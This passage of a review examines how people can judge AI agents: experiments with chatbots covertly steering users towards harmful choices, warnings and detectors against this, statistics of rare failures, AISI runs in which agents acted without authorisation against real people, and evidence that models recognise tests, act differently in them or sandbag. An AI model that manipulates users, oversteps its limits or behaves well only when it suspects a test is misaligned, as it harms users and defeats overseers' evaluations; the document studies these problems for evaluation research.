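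| Adviser | Shifts to a harmful option: purchases | Shifts to a harmful option: emotional problems | Called helpful: purchases | Called helpful: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 instead of 28.3 per cent for the neutral adviser on purchases, and 62.3 instead of 61.4 per cent for the adviser with only a hidden objective. The table uses the figures from the results section, which add up to 100 per cent with the other outcomes reported there. By either set of figures, the hidden objective made harmful shifts far more common. These shifts include moves from one harmful option to another.

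Participants' opinions of the advisers barely reflected this. For purchases, 63 of the 76 people with a manipulative adviser called it helpful, as did 39 of the 40 with the neutral one. If an adviser were equally likely to be manipulative or neutral, hearing someone call it helpful would reduce the chance that it was manipulative from 50 to about 46 per cent.

Suspicion was more informative. The researchers did not ask whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but 16 of those 76 people mentioned signs of influence, and none of the 40 did. An unprompted mention was therefore good evidence of manipulation, but most of the 76 did not make one. Some of them may have had unspoken doubts. On emotional problems, fewer than one in ten people mentioned any influence from either manipulative adviser, and the difference from the neutral adviser was not statistically reliable.

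Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not lead to more harmful shifts. The adviser mostly used pleasant tactics. It tried to associate an option with good feelings in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems, but used guilt in only 2 and 5 per cent, respectively. Participants would have had to recognise encouragement as a warning sign, even though good advisers also encourage people.

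However, the choices were hypothetical. Participants acted on a request the researchers had written, about unbranded products that did not exist, and lost nothing by choosing badly. People spending their own money might check an adviser's claims more carefully. They might also already prefer a particular brand, which would make them harder to persuade.

Telling people that their adviser is an AI would not solve the problem, because these participants already knew. Fabian Herweg, an economist who worked on an experiment with biased AI investment advice, similarly argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what ultimately matter.

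### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Someone can notice manipulation and still give in to it, or resist it without noticing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether people noticed a chatbot's manipulation and whether they gave in to it. In the study, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to be manipulative in ten of the 28 turns across the two conversations. In these turns it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in an unrequested topic or encouraged something harmful. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. After each of the ten turns, they also had to decide whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

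The researchers randomly gave 120 of the participants one of four kinds of help. Some participants read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and some of those who read it also had to write an example. Others had a cartoon watchdog beside the chat. A separate language model checked each message, and if it detected manipulation, the dog barked and asked the user to think again. Some users could dismiss the warning, while others had to write a reply before continuing.

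| Help given | Manipulative turns flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning, reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged nothing. They may have noticed more than this suggests, since those without a briefing had no definitions of manipulation to go by, and any participant may have noticed manipulation without bothering to click. But when participants were later asked how much manipulation there had been, their answers did not differ reliably between groups either.

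Only the dismissable warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's suggestions. For example, the chatbot warmly described a Paris hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those with the dismissable warning. Yet people with this warning flagged about as few messages as those without help. The difference between the two kinds of live warning could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that requiring a reply made the warning worse.

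It is also unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more cautious. Nearly a third of the dismissable warnings appeared on turns that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. The researchers checked a sample of such turns by hand and found manipulation in only 2 per cent, so most of these warnings were probably false alarms. The figures for suggestions followed cover only the manipulative turns, so they do not show whether people also rejected good advice. No group received the same suggestions without the manipulation, and some people with no help may have followed them simply because they seemed reasonable.

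Other results also showed a gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it. People who did better on a test of recognising misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed about as many suggestions. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have had human experiences most often, in 14 per cent of cases, but followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with those claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an earlier shopping experiment in which people who realised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

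### Warnings that explain the manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 488 people. Each person rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100, then discussed the topic with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The chatbot secretly tried to push everyone towards a harmful conclusion. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

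About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled the chatbot's replies with the kind of pressure they applied. Users could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative words and read about the tactic used and the hidden goal it might serve.

People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, while people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. The group with DISARM also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. However, both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions, so someone the chatbot had misled could come away surer than before.

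DISARM reduced people's willingness to act on the chatbot's advice less than it lowered their opinion of its ethics, so it again seems to have helped people notice manipulation more than resist it. Even with the warnings, people offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. People who argued with its claims more often moved slightly less towards its conclusion, but challenging its motives more often was not reliably linked to moving less. People chose their own replies, so this doesn't show that arguing works better. Still, neither this result nor the one from the detective game suggests that accusing a chatbot is an effective way to deal with it.

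The experiment included no honest chatbot, so DISARM's warnings were always at least broadly right. Smith and colleagues therefore could not test whether a false warning would make people reject good advice as readily as a true one made them reject bad advice. There was some sign of indiscriminate distrust, as people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less after the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing than they had before the experiment.

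How easily people notice manipulation also depends on how subtle the researchers make it. In an earlier trial with 12 people, the chatbot was often so blatant that participants recognised its intent without help, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. A developer who wants to manipulate people can make the same adjustment, which means no single detection rate can be right for every agent.

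### Detecting a hidden goal from the text

DISARM relied on information that a real user would lack. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that named its tactic, and the interface used this plan to label the reply. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than expected by chance.

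Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had more success with a narrower task. They studied chat assistants that companies use to advise customers, where the company can give the assistant a secret sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

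Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 imaginary situations like this. Fourteen of the models promoted the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the goal in no more than 2.1 per cent of its replies.

The researchers then trained small language models to tell whether a sales push exploited something the customer had revealed or was ordinary sales talk. In tests with equal numbers of each, the best of these detectors was right 79 per cent of the time from the assistant's reply alone, and 83 per cent when it could also read the customer's message. Larger general-purpose models without this training were right at most 62 per cent of the time. The detectors also worked on models they had not seen in training, but did worse when customers revealed a new kind of vulnerability.

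They missed more exploitation when customers were vulnerable. On the models whose replies they had trained on, they missed 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who had revealed a weakness, compared with 8 to 16 per cent when customers had said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence that comforts a worried customer uses many of the same words as one that exploits the worry. A human judge who takes expressions of concern as a sign of benevolence could make the same mistake.

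It was harder to tell whether a push came from the company's secret goal or would have occurred anyway. When the assistant was instructed to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors trained only on openly promotional replies did little better than chance. Two people who judged 50 such replies got 56 and 66 per cent of them right. With so few replies, the lower score could be due to guessing, but the higher one probably reflects some skill.

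Detectors improved considerably when they were trained on examples of hidden goals, but an auditor may not have examples of the method a particular company uses. Even when the goal was hidden, the detectors could still recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation. A judge may therefore be able to tell that an assistant is treating a customer badly, but not who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up instead of inferring them from the conversation.

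## Why behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in use

Even a judge who recognised every instance of misconduct would see only what the agent did in front of her. To predict how often it will misbehave in use, she needs to know how much a few sessions can reveal about a far larger number of uses, and whether the agent behaves the same way in sessions as it does elsewhere. Even if it does, a few sessions without misconduct rule out less than they seem to.

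### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that the sessions are a fair sample of real use, that each has the same chance $f$ of containing a failure, and that one outcome does not affect another. The chance of $n$ sessions without a failure is then $(1-f)^n$. A judge who has seen no failures can ask how high $f$ could be before her clean record became a one-in-20 fluke. Setting $(1-f)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

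$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is close once $n$ is above about 30.

| Sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

After eight conversations without a failure, a judge cannot rule out that the agent fails in three out of ten. To support a claim that it fails less than once per million conversations, she would need about three million conversations without a failure.

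How sure she should be that the failure rate is below the bound also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand, so the bound alone does not justify being 95 per cent sure. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure that an agent never misbehaves, and thinks that otherwise it misbehaves in one conversation out of 100. Ten clean conversations raise her confidence only to 82 per cent. She would need 81 clean conversations to reach 90 per cent, which is how sure she must be to justify relying on an agent when the loss would be nine times the benefit.

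### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A small sample can also miss misconduct that is fairly common. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In each run, an AI agent took many steps to solve a problem on a simulated network and had access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, sometimes using deception. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

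Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent. At that rate, an observer of five runs would see nothing wrong with probability

$$\left(\frac{112}{122}\right)^5 \approx 0.65.$$

She would have to watch 36 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such action.

The models also differed a great deal. AISI's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). Someone who watched five runs would miss the problem 31 per cent of the time with Mythos 5 and 87 per cent of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had clean records, but over only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. Nine clean runs leave open a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, so the results do not show that any of these five models was safer than Mythos 5.

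The runs were not independent either. AISI traced most of the 19 actions it catalogued to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. When one failure makes others more likely, failures tend to cluster, and a short series of runs can easily miss the clusters. The chance of five clean runs was therefore probably higher than the simple calculation gives.

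The 8.2 per cent figure comes from tests in which AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, AISI's instructions also misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. The figure therefore does not describe how these models behave for the public, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

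Counting failures discards some information, because a model that answers a question safely once might answer it unsafely on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use this information to predict failures that have not happened yet. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times and complies once, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent.

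A wider range of queries is likely to include some with higher elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where they estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

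Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the formula it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should therefore exceed $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 2 per cent. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 test queries, even if the model had never misbehaved in the test.

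Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

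Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of queries instead of the riskiest ten.

A harmful reply that is very unlikely on any one query also becomes likely over enough queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent.

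A judge with only a chat window would struggle to use this method. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read probabilities directly from the model, which takes much less computation than asking the same question thousands of times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate these probabilities. The method searches for rare failures among the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, which, unlike words, can vary gradually. The resulting estimates could be used in Jones's forecasts, but producing them also requires access to the model's internals.

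### When the agent can tell a test from use

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble the real ones. Even if that is true, an agent that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each, so a clean record sets a bound only on its behaviour under test.

Let $a_T$ be the share of test sessions that an agent takes for tests, and $a_U$ the share of real uses that it wrongly takes for tests. Suppose that it misbehaves at rate $f_1$ when it takes a session for a test and at rate $f_0$ when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise alike, its failure rate in use exceeds its failure rate in tests by

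$$(a_T - a_U)(f_0 - f_1).$$

For example, an agent might recognise 90 per cent of tests and mistake 10 per cent of real uses for tests. If it misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does, it will fail in 0.5 per cent of tests and 4.5 per cent of real uses. A judge who ran 300 tests would have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If she saw none, she would calculate an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, which is less than a quarter of the true rate in use. If the agent recognised every test, she would never see a failure, however many tests she ran.

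The gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use disappears if the agent cannot tell the two apart, or if it can but behaves the same in both. The gap is negative if the agent behaves worse when it suspects a test, so the judge will trust it less than she should.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures whether models can tell tests from use, but not their separate tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore poor evidence of how much a test misleads.

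### Whether models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine models whether transcripts came from tests, as The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes. They used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally between tests and real use, and between ordinary chats and agents using software tools. Two people did the same task for comparison.

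The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the human reviewers scored 0.81. The reviewers scored 0.996 on agents' work, so many of those tests must have been easy to recognise. A casual conversation is harder to recognise as a test, which is a small advantage for a judge who assesses an agent by chatting with it.

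Models could also often identify what a test was for. On multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct purpose 93 per cent of the time when told that the transcript came from a test, and 84 per cent of the time when not told. The models' explanations mentioned formatting, artificial-looking web pages and the names of well-known tests.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families they compared, the newest model scored highest. Scores also depended on how the question was worded. A fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose the best questions for each model.

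An AUROC of 0.89 can be compared with the players' 56.6 per cent in the detective game with two chatbots, because both measure how often someone picks the right one of a pair. The bell-curve formula used for that game converts 0.89 to about 81 per cent accuracy on single transcripts if half of them are tests. The tasks are very different, but the models seem to have had much clearer cues than the players.

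The base rate affects the models' judgements too. If only one conversation in 100 is a test, and a model is 81 per cent accurate on both tests and real use, only about 4 per cent of the conversations it takes for tests will be tests. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave well in nearly a fifth of its real conversations. Needham and colleagues found that models guessed "test" too often. However, a model that misbehaved only when the evidence for real use was overwhelming could avoid being caught in most tests, though it would also misbehave less often in use.

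*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Models' answers may also depend on things that have little to do with testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

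### Whether they say so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for signs of evaluation awareness, such as the remark "this might be a test". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes results from work with OpenAI published in September 2025. Evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late snapshot of an experimental model in a long run of reinforcement learning. Some training meant to improve alignment also at least doubled evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3 model.

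System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show similar increases. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that voiced awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by thezvi in November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Such percentages are difficult to compare across companies because companies use different test scenarios and may count different remarks. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale that separates hedged suspicions from confident recognition, and it counts remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" as signs of awareness. A researcher who counted only confident statements would report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

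A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues treat voiced awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. They cite a study in which models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but did not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on an online forum, mentions that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test even though its reasoning showed no sign of this.

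Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether they differ between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the two in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. The difference in activations may reflect how the prompts look more than any recognition of a test.

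*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

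cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed. This matters, because 43 per cent could mean that the model often hid misconduct, or that it often took some harmless step that it would not have taken elsewhere. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the model's safety results up or down.

### Whether they act on it

Researchers can measure the mismatch between test and use most directly by comparing a test with similar cases from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they met during long tasks. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo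 los evalúan* (2026).

All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their outputs expressed suspicion of a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use. A judge who saw only the test would therefore have trusted these models too little.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads). A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has an apparent reason to ignore it.

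These figures do not prove that the guesses caused the failures, since the models could have guessed wrongly in the harder cases. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Saying that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can affect the result, although they matched test cases to real cases only approximately.

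peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a smaller experiment with a different result. It used a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line to say that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

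In the line announcing the test, peralice also told Fable 5.2 what the test measured, which gave the model a strong hint about how to pass. The result therefore need not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test has no significant effect. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative. If the result holds up, a cheating rate measured with that line would be about a fifth of the rate without it.

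Other studies have found mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered models' activations to change their awareness of tests. Safety-related behaviour changed too, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed statements of awareness in models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. Perhaps what a model writes about a test matters less than how it processes the situation internally, but the two studies examined different models and tasks.

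Hua and colleagues have shown that a model's hidden awareness of being tested could make the results misleading, and that researchers could sometimes correct for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. Because they created the difference themselves, the experiment does not show how often it arises in ordinary training.

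OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. On one occasion, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### Innocent explanations

An agent may behave differently in a test than in use because the tasks differ, without trying to deceive anyone. Test designers often choose difficult or tempting cases, so an agent could fail more often in tests than in use even if it did not know it was being tested.

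Models may also respond to the format of a test without recognising that it is a test. A model may have learned to answer an exam-style question differently from a customer's rambling request. One of the works cited in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether evaluation awareness is just sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) gives a partial answer in its title. If larger models rely more on the situation a prompt describes, changing the prompt's layout will do less to hide a test from them.

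A model could correctly recognise a test and have a legitimate reason to act differently in it. Li and colleagues note that models may behave badly because they detect that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Similarly, a person who strolls out of the building in a fire drill might run from a real fire. Someone who watched the drill would be wrong to predict that he would stroll in a real fire, but would have no reason to call him deceitful.

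Training can also produce a narrow habit that only tests bring out. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes research at Anthropic by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks that rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But researchers could get it to do such things by telling it they would grade the result and making the grader clearly visible. A test with an obvious scoring system would therefore have made this model look more dangerous than it was in ordinary conversation.

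*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) for evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may also make them behave more safely, even if they never mention a test. This would not be evidence of any plan, but if the safer behaviour appeared only in situations that resembled published tests, a good result would be a poor guide to how the models behave in other situations.

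A judge deciding whether to rely on an agent can try to measure the gap between its behaviour in tests and in use without settling what causes it. The cause matters more when she wants to predict how the agent will behave in a new setting. A model with a hidden objective might adapt to any setting that gave it an opportunity to pursue that objective, whereas a habit linked to visible scoring should matter less where there is no scoring.

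### Typical and best performance at work

Employers have long faced a milder version of this problem. Work psychologists distinguish between a person's maximum and typical performance. Maximum performance is how well people do for a short time when they know someone is assessing them and accept that they should try their hardest. Typical performance is how well they do over ordinary weeks. A cashier who scans 30 items a minute in a timed trial might average 18 on a normal shift, while a colleague who scans 25 in the trial might average 22.

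The trial mainly shows what the cashier can do, while his ordinary work also shows how much effort he chooses to make. Like the trial, a session with an AI system is short and closely watched, and someone will judge the result. It is therefore better suited to assessing ability than benevolence or integrity, which have to persist when nobody is checking.

However, people slacken off partly because effort is tiring, and a language model does not tire in that way. If a model behaves less well in use than in a test, the cause is more likely to be the tasks, the surroundings or how it interprets the situation. A bonus might bring the cashier's ordinary speed closer to his best, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that has learned two different ways of behaving.

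A test may not show an AI system at its best. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's warning, in its 2026 Risk Report, that models could "sandbag", meaning deliberately do worse in a test than they can. A model might do this because a person told it to, or to seem less dangerous and so improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A cashier who wanted an easy job could likewise scan slowly in a trial shift, but job applicants rarely gain by looking incompetent.

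### Making tests more realistic

If a test looked exactly like use, an agent could not treat the two differently. Developers can make tests more like use by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a technique from Williams and colleagues (2025), which removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. The user's words are real, but the earlier replies still come from another model. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the latest messages, traces of the original model still affected how realistic other models judged the conversation to be.

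*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's broader version of the idea. The researchers simulated a new model's deployment before release and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave afterwards. The model showed signs of identifying the interaction as a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

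The method also seemed to predict misconduct better in the categories that mattered most, those whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its estimates were more accurate than those based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 such categories, and more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. These numbers are small, and if the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce at least 8 wins out of 11 about 11 per cent of the time, and 4 out of 4 about 6 per cent of the time. The predictions are promising, but matching rates of awareness do not show that the simulation catches every important failure.

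A test meant to predict a model's conduct should arouse as much suspicion as real use does, and models sometimes suspect a test in real use too. In an online discussion of the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a commenter gives the example of a software tool that returns an error, or a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it. A simulation in which nothing unexpected happens might therefore arouse less suspicion than ordinary work.

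Simulated tools are harder to make convincing than simulated conversations. If a model opens the same message twice in a fake email system and gets two different versions, the difference is good evidence that the system is not real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), as summarised by Infobae, finds that each generation of models is better at spotting such inconsistencies, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI still uses fixed sets of tests to compare models and notice when one gets worse, but these comparisons may be misleading if the newer model recognises more of the tests.

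Business Standard reports that Anthropic has tried to make its test scenarios more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts and giving them realistic infrastructure. The company admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A fall in measured awareness after these changes could therefore mean that models recognised tests less often, or that they showed fewer signs of recognising them.

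Realistic tests also carry risks when an agent can act. AISI gave its agents access to the real internet partly to measure what they could really do, and some of them used it against real people. Even so, AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. It now plans tighter network controls that keep as much realism as possible, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. An agent may notice these controls, and a judge would then have to consider whether it was behaving well because of them.

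## What laboratory tests of social competence measure

A test can mislead a judge even if the agent behaves the same way in use, because the test may measure something other than trustworthiness. Researchers test social competence in several ways, where social competence means skill in conversation, reading other people's states of mind and responding appropriately. An agent that scores well on these tests will probably make a good impression in a session, so it matters how well a good score predicts what the agent will do.

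### The main kinds of test

Researchers still run Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to identify which of two respondents is the machine. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Finnish version, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, in which one judge asked, "If you met your 10-year-old self, what tips would you give?" One respondent advised worrying less about other people's opinions, and the other recommended buying Bitcoin at 18 and exercising.

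Theory-of-mind tasks test whether someone can work out what another person believes, wants or means. In a typical item, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out. The person taking the test has to say where Anna will look for them. The right answer is the drawer, because Anna doesn't know Ben moved them. Harder items, such as those in the Strange Stories test, require explaining why a character said something that was not literally true, for instance to spare someone's feelings. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) combines the Strange Stories test with the imitation game by having people and GPT-5 judge answers given by other people and by GPT-5.

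Some emotional-intelligence questionnaires ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "I can usually tell when a friend is upset." A language model's answer to this shows only how it describes itself. Others describe a situation, such as a colleague snapping at you after her project has been cancelled, and ask for the best of four responses. These questions have better and worse answers, but someone who picks the kindest reply on the test can still snap back at a real colleague.

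Simulated social tasks require an agent to act as well as answer questions. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced an environment in which two agents play characters in a scenario, each with a private goal. For example, a student might want a good price for an old sofa while her neighbour wants to buy it as cheaply as possible. The characters can talk, gesture and act. According to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), GPT-4 and human raters then score each agent on seven dimensions: believability, relationship, knowledge, secrets, social rules, financial and material benefits, and how far it achieved its goal.

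### Passing for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the most thorough recent results for the imitation game. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge had up to five minutes to exchange text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

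The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included background information such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| AI system | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
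|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with minimal prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 with minimal prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o with minimal prompt | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 185 of 254 games. Guessing would have led them to choose it in about half, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. With the minimal prompt, they chose the same model in just over a third of its games.

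Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s program, to check that the judges could recognise a weak imitation, and they mostly could. Some who judged ELIZA to be human gave reasons such as "I don't think AI would be so rude", so they may have been comparing it with the polite assistants they knew.

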